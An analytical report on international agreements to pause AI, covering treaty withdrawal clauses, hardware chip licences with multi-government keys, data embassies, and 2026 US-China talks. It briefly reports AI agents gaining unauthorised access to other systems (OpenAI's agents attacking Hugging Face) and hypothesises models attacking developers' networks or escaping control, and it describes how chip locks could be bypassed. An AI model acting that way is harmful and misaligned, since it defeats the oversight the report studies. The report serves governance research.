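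In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against future attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", and he pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The attacks he feared had not happened, and the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier. No court or committee reviewed whether these events were extraordinary, because the withdrawal clause left that decision to the departing state. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not try to prevent it.

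The United States waited the full six-month notice period before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. Within days, it began building missile silos in Alaska that the treaty would have forbidden, and Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another nuclear agreement. The notice period gave Russia time to respond but did not change the American decision. A president who wanted to leave an AI treaty with the same withdrawal clause could cite a rival's new data centre or a new assessment of the risks.

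North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more disputed. The treaty bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons and subjects them to inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 after inspectors asked to visit undeclared sites, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The following month it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of the original notice period remained.

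Many states have never recognised this withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The dispute made little difference to the weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the sanctions the UN Security Council then imposed did not make it give up its weapons.

North Korea's case helps explain why Scher and colleagues want a departing state to surrender its chips. North Korea kept its reactor and the plutonium from it, so the legal arguments came too late. But their rule requires the departing state to cooperate for a year with inspectors it may prefer to expel, as North Korea did. If it refuses, the remaining members can only put pressure on it or attack. They might threaten a small country that has a few data centres, but threatening to bomb those in the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

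### Conditions for relaxing a halt

Finke proposes giving the parties an agreed way to loosen the halt, to make early exits less tempting. He assumes a treaty in which China and the NATO states cap the computing power used in training. They would raise the cap, probably in several steps, when a relaxation condition was met.

He judges possible conditions by four standards. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition should hold only once the danger has really fallen. After that come respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four:

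- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race again.
- A period without serious AI incidents is also fairly easy to verify. However, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose, and safe experience with weaker models proves little about stronger ones.
- A single global AI project would reduce competition, but states have rarely accepted anything like it, and a country whose participation was essential could keep the halt in place by staying out.
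- Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI is the most accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how to measure it.

One of Finke's examples shows how hard that measurement is. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break the safeguards on an AI system, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it even though the safeguards could be broken within days.

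Finke therefore recommends starting the halt before the parties have agreed on a condition. A new organisation would have five years to propose one, and the parties would have to accept it. If they could not agree, they might extend the treaty for two more years or let it end. A government that wanted to end the halt could apparently refuse every proposal and wait for the treaty to expire. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a deadlock would instead prolong the halt, which continues until both the United States and China agree to loosen it.

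### The case for four months' notice

A government might not be willing to wait five years, so Finke also includes a withdrawal clause with four months' notice. If a country outside the treaty that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them, the members should be able to leave and resume training before it catches up. Finke takes building times from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four. With a longer notice period, the outsider might start training while the members were still bound by the treaty.

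Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 72 percent of which had longer notice periods.

His calculation depends heavily on the treaty's cap. He assumes one so high that a run would need a whole modern data centre. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations, an outsider could pass the cap with far less hardware. If 16 H100s need two years, 1,000 need about twelve days, and they would fit in an existing building. Finke accepts that building times could shrink if the treaty restricted smaller facilities. The members would also have to detect the construction on the day it began and give notice immediately, since any delay would shrink their margin.

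The two proposals also assume different responses to an outsider. Under Finke's proposal, members would leave the treaty and race, so they need a quick exit. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop the outsider with export controls, sanctions or force, so they can accept a slow one. If that pressure failed, an outsider could spend four months building and eight months training before a government that had promised twelve months' notice was free to respond.

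### Whether an easy exit makes a halt worthless

If the United States and China stopped large training runs under Finke's terms but kept their data centres, either could give notice in January and resume in May. Knowing this, both would have reason to keep engineers and plans ready, and each side's preparations would make the other more nervous. Scher and colleagues argue that one country's departure could lead others to follow, so they want high barriers to leaving. On this view, a halt on Finke's terms would guarantee little more than four months' notice before large training runs resumed.

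Finke replies that governments may not join if they cannot leave. Their views on the risks and benefits of AI will probably change faster than their views on most other subjects, and no president wants to need a rival's permission to leave after such a change. A government that felt trapped might also cheat, and four months' warning is much better than discovering a secret training run after it has finished.

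The historical record partly supports this reply. Only one state has tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in more than fifty years, and none has left the Biological Weapons Convention, although both require only three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, although it allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. But most members of these treaties had little to gain from leaving. A country that believed a few months of training would give it a decisive lead would be far more tempted to leave, and it could act on that belief much faster than it could build a nuclear arsenal.

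The hardware a departing state keeps probably matters more than how much notice it gives. A country that keeps all its data centres can start training the day after it leaves, even if leaving takes twelve months, whereas a country that leaves in four months without its chips threatens nobody for years. Scher and colleagues are right to focus on the chips, but the United States and China are the countries least likely to hand theirs over and the hardest to force. Shared control over the chips from the start might partly solve this problem.

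The notice period for leaving could also depend on the reason. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The parties could build on this by allowing exit on four months' notice only when inspectors had confirmed that an outsider was preparing a large training run, and requiring much longer notice otherwise. Each government would then have less to fear if the other changed its mind, but they would still have to agree in advance on whose inspectors to believe.

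## Computing power under shared or foreign control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a departing state to give up its AI chips, but nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply. Some engineers propose chips that run only while several governments consent. A government that left the treaty with its chips could then find that they no longer worked. States can also share control more simply by placing their computers on one another's territory. Both arrangements affect who can restart an AI system even more than who can stop it.

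### Chips that need permission to run

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one such design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all its data would pass. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

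The guarantee processor could prove to a foreign government that the AI chip had not been used in a large training run. It could also refuse any computation the owner had no valid licence for. Under threshold key control, each participating government would sign licences with its own secret key, and the device would check whether enough governments had signed.

Governments can reliably stop a chip only by letting its licence expire. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. The owner cannot forge a renewal, so the chip stops when governments withhold one.

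The length of a licence therefore determines how quickly a pause takes effect. If licences lasted three months, the period Petrie and Aarne use as an example for software updates, a government that decided to pause the day after a renewal would wait almost three months for the chips to stop. To switch off a dangerous model over a weekend, governments would need licences that lasted about a day and would have to sign new ones daily.

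A licence could also limit the number of operations instead of the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in its plan for a global "Compute Pause Button". A chip would stop or slow severely once it had used up its licensed operations, so a developer could not finish a large training run without asking for more. These licences suit a training pause better than a deployment pause, because a finished model can answer many harmful questions with few operations.

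### The arithmetic of threshold key control

Suppose that *n* governments hold keys and *k* of them must sign before the chips may run. The chips stop when fewer than *k* governments are willing to sign, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, but the remaining *k* governments could then still sign.)

Suppose each of five governments independently wants a stop with a probability of 0.1. If all five must sign, one refusal causes a stop. The chance that all five sign is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance of a stop is about 41 percent. If only three must sign, a stop takes at least three refusals, and its chance is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent.

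| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Chance of a stop | Chance of a stop if one particular government wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The last column shows how much power a key gives a government that wants to stop the others' chips. If every keyholder must sign for the chips to run, the government can always stop them by refusing. If three signatures are enough, it needs two allies who also refuse, and will find them only about one time in twenty.

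Real governments would not decide independently, since they often share intelligence and allies tend to vote together. If all five always reacted the same way, the chance of a stop would be 10 percent under every rule. Unanimity is most valuable to a government that has noticed a danger the others have missed or prefer to ignore.

Even a weak key would give a country without a frontier developer more influence over pauses than it has now. Brazil cannot order a training pause in Texas today, but under a unanimity rule it could cause one by withholding its signature. The leading states might not offer Brazil its own key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could hold one jointly, but Brazil would then have to persuade its group before it could block training.

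### Restarts, mistakes and threats

The same rule decides when the chips may run again. If an alarming incident has stopped them and each government independently has a 50 percent chance of signing a new licence, the chance that all five sign is about 3 percent, while the chance that at least three sign is 50 percent. Unanimity therefore lets one government begin a pause and the same or another government prolong it.

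Requiring unanimity also makes a mistaken stop more likely. If five governments renew the licences every month and each wrongly refuses 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year is about 45 percent under unanimity and about 0.01 percent if three signatures suffice. Daily licences would allow a faster stop in a real emergency, but they would also create about thirty times as many occasions for a missed signature, a cyberattack on a signing office or a quarrel between ministries.

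A government might also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a tariff dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a government has secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips. It could then withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips. Requiring fewer signatures makes such threats harder but does not rule them out. If three governments hold keys and two must sign, two can still collude to extract concessions from the third.

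None of this prevents a state from pausing AI on its own territory, because a chip with a foreign signature permitting it to run still needs electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that this would also stop any important non-AI work in the same building, and so recommends keeping such work separate from AI work.

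Under the agreement, a state gives up the freedom to resume after a pause. If the United States unplugged its data centres for a month, it could plug them back in, but its licences might have expired. A government that expected its rivals to refuse new licences might hesitate to pause at all. The agreement could reduce this fear by guaranteeing that a voluntary pause would not affect a state's existing licences.

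### What happens when governments disagree

A lock on a chip can be designed to make either running or stopping the chip easier. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approving government must sign a new rule, but a smaller number can extend the rules already in force. A government that wanted to add a ban on large training runs would need all the others to agree, so the government least worried about AI could veto it. If one signature were enough for an extension, that government could also keep the chips running under the old rules. A state could therefore be one of the approving governments and still be unable to pause anything outside its own borders.

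The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has a similar bias. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the treaty's verification methods, and the Executive Council could disable chips this way if it could not confirm that a state was complying. But the United States and China could each veto the use of this power against their own chips. If chips instead needed expiring licences signed by both countries, either country could stop the other's chips by not signing.

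Making extensions easy also makes cheating easier. A government could agree with the others on stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority for extensions, making chips report which rules they are running, or building signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions. They concede that each remedy has limits. For example, a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site.

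Chips could fall back on a restricted mode when their permission expires, which would soften the consequences of a disagreement. They could still work in small groups or run models that governments had already approved as safe, so a deadlock would halt frontier training without switching off a hospital's software. But if that approval were irrevocable, governments could not use the locks to stop an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues recognise this risk and also consider the restricted mode technically very difficult.

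States could avoid most of these problems by using the guarantee processors only to verify what the chips do. Each state would then keep full control over its own pauses, and the others could see whether it had stopped. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, partly because no state would have to fear that a rival had secretly bypassed the enforcement while everyone else remained bound by it.

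### How mature the locks are

No government can use this system yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms for controlling AI chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. A budget licence requires the chip itself to count operations, which is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this feature, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

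Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic. They estimate two to five years for the full design with a guarantee processor, and one to three years for licences that use software updates on existing chips. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They also think a determined state could very probably defeat the software version unless inspectors guarded the chips with cameras and seals.

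Making the locks is probably easier than making them trustworthy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating one of them. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But they would be exposed across the chip's surface. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it gives an attacker a single target.

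Governments would also worry that the manufacturer had deliberately left hidden faults. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also examine one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this check would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. It might deter a large fraud but would probably miss a few compromised devices, which could be enough to steal a powerful model.

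Even perfect locks would not affect chips that lack them. Koopmanschap and Barten report a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public sources have located only 15 percent in particular buildings. They have traced most of the rest to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could do better, though small sites would remain hard to find.

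For now, shared control would depend mainly on inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include inspections of data centres, four include off-switches, and only three include licences in the chips' software. Inspectors can check whether a state has switched off its computers, but they cannot switch them off from abroad if the state refuses.

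### Joint AI projects

States could instead build advanced AI together in one place, which would remove many of the technical problems. Aarne and Petrie point out that the project would not need guarantee processors, since its members would already see what it was doing. The members would still need a way to check that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie call joint development a significant political demand, though they think arrangements for sharing models or vetoing training runs could gradually lead to it.

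In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a narrower project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. Belfield also suggests that advanced chips could require several parties to sign before a frontier training run begins. A member could use such a rule to block a run it distrusted. But if the rule covered only the start, a member that became worried halfway through could not use it to stop the run. Members would keep the power to pause only if the run required them to renew their consent during training.

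A member that has moved its AI research to a joint project has little left to pause at home. It can still keep the finished model off its own market, recall its staff and stop paying, but the training continues unless the project's rules let it block the work. Suppose five states share a site in Canada, and stopping work there requires a majority vote. Each state would need two others to vote with it, though Canada could also cut the electricity. That might break the agreement, but the other members could not restart the computers without Canada's help.

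A state that owns part of a shared facility can lose the use of it if relations worsen with the country that physically controls it. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France. After the 1979 revolution, the two countries fell into a dispute over the contract, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. A member of a joint AI project could similarly own a tenth of the project's computers and lose all access to them.

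### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A state can also keep sole control of its own computers but place them in another country. Estonia does this with copies of its most important government records, including its population and land registers. It wants the state to keep working if an invasion or a cyberattack disables the servers at home. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to house the copies in a government data centre at Betzdorf.

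People call Estonia's site in Luxembourg a data embassy, although it has no diplomats and is governed by its own agreement rather than the ordinary rules for embassies. Luxembourg agreed that the premises would be inviolable, so its officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. It also gave the equipment and data immunity from search and seizure.

Luxembourg therefore gave up the usual means of enforcing an order inside those rooms. If Estonia ran a dangerous AI model there, Luxembourg's police could not seize the servers, and its inspectors could not enter to check what they were doing. The present risk is negligible because the site stores public records and is not used to train AI, but the same immunity would matter much more for a building with 100,000 AI chips.

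But immunity for the rooms does not give Estonia control over the power station or the cables outside, and Luxembourg could physically disconnect both. Doing so without an emergency would almost certainly break Luxembourg's promise to host the servers, and would give Estonia good reason to move them elsewhere.

Cutting the data connection would quickly prevent a model from serving users outside the building, but a training run that already had its data could continue. Cutting the electricity would stop both the service and the training, but only after the batteries and generators ran out. Data centres often keep enough fuel for many hours, and Luxembourg's officials could not enter to switch off the generators without Estonia's consent.

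### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft law that would have applied a similar idea to commercial AI. It hoped to attract foreign governments and companies by letting them use data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. The draft described three arrangements:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, with immunities set out in an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
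- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the foreign government's law, again on the basis of an agreement between the two governments.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts could help to enforce that state's court orders.

The draft went further than Estonia's agreement because it covered companies as well as governments. In an extended hub, Saudi regulators would have given up much of their legal power over a commercial data centre in their own country. To pause training there, they would normally have had to ask the foreign government to order it.

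That government might have been unable to order a pause. Perez's survey found that few countries have a legal power to stop AI, and if a hub were under the law of a country without one, neither government would have had that authority. A host could avoid this by accepting only guests whose law allowed an emergency stop, or by reserving that power for itself in the agreement.

Saudi Arabia would have kept physical control of the electricity and the cables, as Luxembourg does. Its agreements with guest governments could have restricted when it might use that control, and a guest investing billions would surely have asked for such a restriction. A large AI data centre also depends far more on its host than a few racks of government records do, because it may need as much electricity as a city and its owner cannot easily move it.

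In practice, a hub of this kind resembles threshold key control with two keys. The guest can order the computers off under its own law, and the host can cut the power, so they run only while both consent. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting a stop, the chance of a stop would be 19 percent. The guest also benefits, because if an American company trained its models in an extended hub under American law, the US government would keep legal power over the training that it might otherwise lose when the company moved abroad.

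Public consultation on the draft law closed in May 2025, and the law had not been adopted by the end of that year. The draft shows what one host was willing to offer, but not how a guest would react if the host cut the power during a dispute.

### When a state's own services run abroad

Many governments use computers abroad without any special agreement. If a Portuguese hospital relies on an AI service that runs in Virginia, the Portuguese government can tell the hospital to close its account, which takes minutes, but neither the government nor the hospital can check whether the provider has deleted the hospital's data.

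Portugal would have a harder problem if the United States wanted the service shut off and Portugal wanted to keep it. American allies had this problem when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A contract might entitle the hospital to compensation, but it would not restore the service while the provider was under a government order.

Estonia's arrangement suggests a better defence, because the servers in Luxembourg hold copies of records that Estonia also keeps at home. If Luxembourg cut the power, Estonia's services would keep running. Portugal could similarly require its hospitals to keep a simpler system on local servers or contract with a second provider under another country's law. The second provider would help less if both providers used the same American model. A local copy of an open model would avoid that dependence, but it might be less capable, and Portugal would have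 to maintain it.

Hardware guarantees could eventually offer something in between. Aarne and Petrie describe a way for a developer to send a model to another state's chips so that the state can use it privately but cannot copy the weights or remove the safeguards. If the developer also made this access permanent, Portugal could keep using the model whatever Washington ordered. But if the model later proved dangerous, the developer and the American government would have to rely on Portugal to switch it off.

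## Whether agreement with rivals makes a national pause easier

Locks on AI chips could enforce a joint pause between rivals, but the rivals would first have to want one. During 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down together, and the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers. Neither step obliges a government to pause, but both could still affect a national pause, because a government that fears falling behind may stop only if it expects its rival to stop too.

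### Requests and promises from the companies

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause, and their statement placed no duty on the government. They were worried because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

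In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company can take that step alone, but the second requires other companies to agree. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, so the second step might also need a government's permission.

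On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

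The board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problem, and the fix might sometimes be a pause, but none of the four promises commits the company to stop. The government promised even less. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories thought it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. An executive order issued the same day gave officials one task, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. If Congress ever creates a power to stop such systems, that power might apply only to what the definition covers.

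### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, as President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses the term AI. The two sides will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

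Each government must therefore talk to the other and have a way to pass on warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before exchanging warnings, both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A government that received such a warning might pause a model sooner, but it could also do nothing.

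On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that this still involved no commitment to slow AI development. Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, it would limit how their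 armies use AI but not which models they train.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government appeared to have promised to slow down. Meanwhile, their rivalry over hardware had intensified. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected.

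### Why a state might refuse to pause alone

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If the United States stopped training for a year and China did not, China would gain a year of progress that could greatly benefit its army and economy. The pause might also fail to prevent the harm that prompted it, since a Chinese developer could build the same dangerous system. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so both countries continue even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

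The argument is much weaker if the harm is local. Malaysia and Indonesia, for example, had no reason to wait for other countries before blocking Grok. It is also weaker for a state with a large lead, as Barnett and Scher accept, since a country two years ahead would still be well ahead after a three-month pause.

### Three versions of the same choice

An invented example shows when each side of this dispute is right. Two rival states each decide whether to pause training advanced AI for a year. Each wants to minimize its own loss, which is in arbitrary units and includes everything the state fears, from an AI disaster to military weakness.

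| Case | Both continue | Both pause | Pause alone | Continue while the rival pauses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | 30 | 5 | 35 | 15 | Neither pauses alone, but a joint pause holds |
| Mostly domestic harm | 30 | 5 | 15 | 15 | The state pauses whatever its rival does |
| Strong temptation to cheat | 30 | 5 | 35 | 0 | A joint pause needs verification or penalties |

In the case of shared danger, a state whose rival continues loses 30 by continuing and 35 by pausing, so it continues. If the rival pauses, the state loses 15 by continuing, because its own AI could still cause a disaster, and only 5 by pausing, so it pauses too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states can be stuck in the race, but if they reached a joint pause, both would stay in it without being threatened.

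Pausing can be a state's better choice even if it is unsure that its rival will pause. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pause, a state expects to lose 35 − 30*p* by pausing and 30 − 15*p* by continuing, so pausing is better once *p* is above one third. An agreement makes a national pause easier here simply by making each government more confident that the other will pause, and even a fairly weak agreement might be enough.

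One state could also pause first. With these numbers, a rival that sees the first state pause, and expects it to stay paused, will follow. Suppose losses build up evenly over the year and the rival needs two months to follow. The first state then loses 35 × 2/12 + 5 × 10/12, or 10 units, instead of 30. If the rival has not moved after two months and the first state resumes, its total loss is about 31, so the attempt adds less than one unit. This supports Barnett and Scher's idea that the United States might halt first and negotiate from there. However, real losses may not build up evenly, and two months of lost progress at a critical moment could do far more harm than two months in an ordinary year.

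### A state that gains by pausing alone

Suppose instead that most of the harm comes from domestic models, and that if the rival continues, the state loses 15 by pausing and 30 by continuing. If the rival pauses, the state loses 5 by pausing and 15 by continuing. It should pause either way, and a government that says it must first wait for an agreement is mistaken about its own interests. The same is true for any loss from pausing alone below 30. A large lead could also make pausing alone the better choice, because a state that will still be ahead after the pause loses little by it.

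Agreement is still worth having, because the state's loss would fall from 15 to 5 if its rival joined. But the state can seek that agreement after it has paused. The rival may also join without being asked, because if it has the losses of the first case, it does better by pausing once the state has paused.

Several pauses in 2026 fit this pattern. The United States suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any promise from China. OpenAI paused its training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it did not wait for its competitors. These pauses required less sacrifice than a national halt would, because one covered two products and the other a single company. They are good evidence that a state can act alone for a few weeks, but not that it would stop all advanced training for a year.

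### A state that is tempted to cheat

In the last case, a state that pauses alone again loses 35, but one that continues while its rival pauses now loses nothing, perhaps because it expects the power of being the only one with advanced AI to make up for the danger. If the rival continues, the state loses 30 by continuing and 35 by pausing. If the rival pauses, the state loses 0 by continuing and 5 by pausing. Continuing is better by 5 either way, so more confidence that the rival will pause does not make pausing the better choice. Both states continue and lose 30 each, when they could have lost 5 each by both pausing.

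This is a true prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios drew for AI companies in July. Governments can escape it by making the expected penalty for cheating greater than 5. If they could detect every violation, a penalty of 6 would be enough, perhaps through sanctions. If they detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

They could also rely on inspection and the threat to resume. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating immediately restarts its own training, so that both lose 30. If inspectors have a probability *q* of catching the cheat early, the cheat loses an average of 30*q*, which is more than 5 when *q* is above one sixth. This threshold seems encouragingly low, but it assumes that the honest state loses nothing important before it finds out. If inspectors usually discover a secret training run only after it has finished, the cheat keeps most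 of what it gained and the threat to resume deters it much less. Draft treaties that put inspectors at every large data centre address this case, as do chips that report what they have computed.

### What the 2026 talks can and cannot change

Much of the disagreement about the talks is over which of these cases applies to the United States and China. Bessent's remark in June suggests that Washington thinks it would lose a great deal by pausing alone, which rules out the domestic case for a long training pause. Whether talks can then lead to a joint pause depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own AI would be if the other country stopped.

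If both governments believe their own models could escape control, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could help a great deal. A warning from Beijing about a Chinese model that had attacked its developer's network might persuade American officials that their own models could do the same. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's article on the incident channel, thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He also suspects that September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

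If either government sees the other's restraint mainly as an opportunity, talking will not be enough, and the dialogue provides no inspectors or penalties. The White House accord provides auditors, but they will report to the boards of American companies, and nobody has proposed sharing their findings with China.

A government may also believe that a joint pause would be no better than the race, which none of the three cases covers. In Shenzhen, according to VOA, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Such a government might put the loss from both countries continuing at 3 instead of 30. It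 would then refuse a joint pause with a loss of 5, even if verification were perfect. Agreement helps governments that already want everyone to stop, but it does little to persuade the others.

American and Chinese officials were far apart in their previous attempt at an official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, and the meeting made no meaningful progress. Carnegie also argues against any deal in which the United States relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Chips would be an obvious way to compensate China for pausing, but if the agreement collapsed, China could use them to train larger models, and the United States would lose more from having trusted China.

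### Spending a lead too early

A state with a long enough lead to pause alone may still regret doing so. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead of its rivals and pauses for six months because one of its models is good at hacking. Two years later, its developers build a system that could automate AI research, and they want eight months to make it safe before they use it. If the lead is still only six months, they must either hurry or let a rival build a similar system first. The government might have prevented more harm by keeping the six months for the later system.

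The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may have had something like this in mind when they asked for the means to slow down later rather than a pause in July. However, competitors can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, steal its weights, or learn from published research, so a twelve-month lead may have shrunk to three months by the time the government wants to use it. An early pause may also teach officials how to run a later one. The objection applies most to a long training pause with no particular purpose and hardly at all to a short deployment pause.

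### Waiting for an agreement that never comes

Waiting for a rival to agree is also risky, because a government can say for years that it would pause if its rival did, without giving anything up. If the rival says the same, each can blame the other. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Negotiations between two hostile governments are likely to be even slower. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, saying a pause "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

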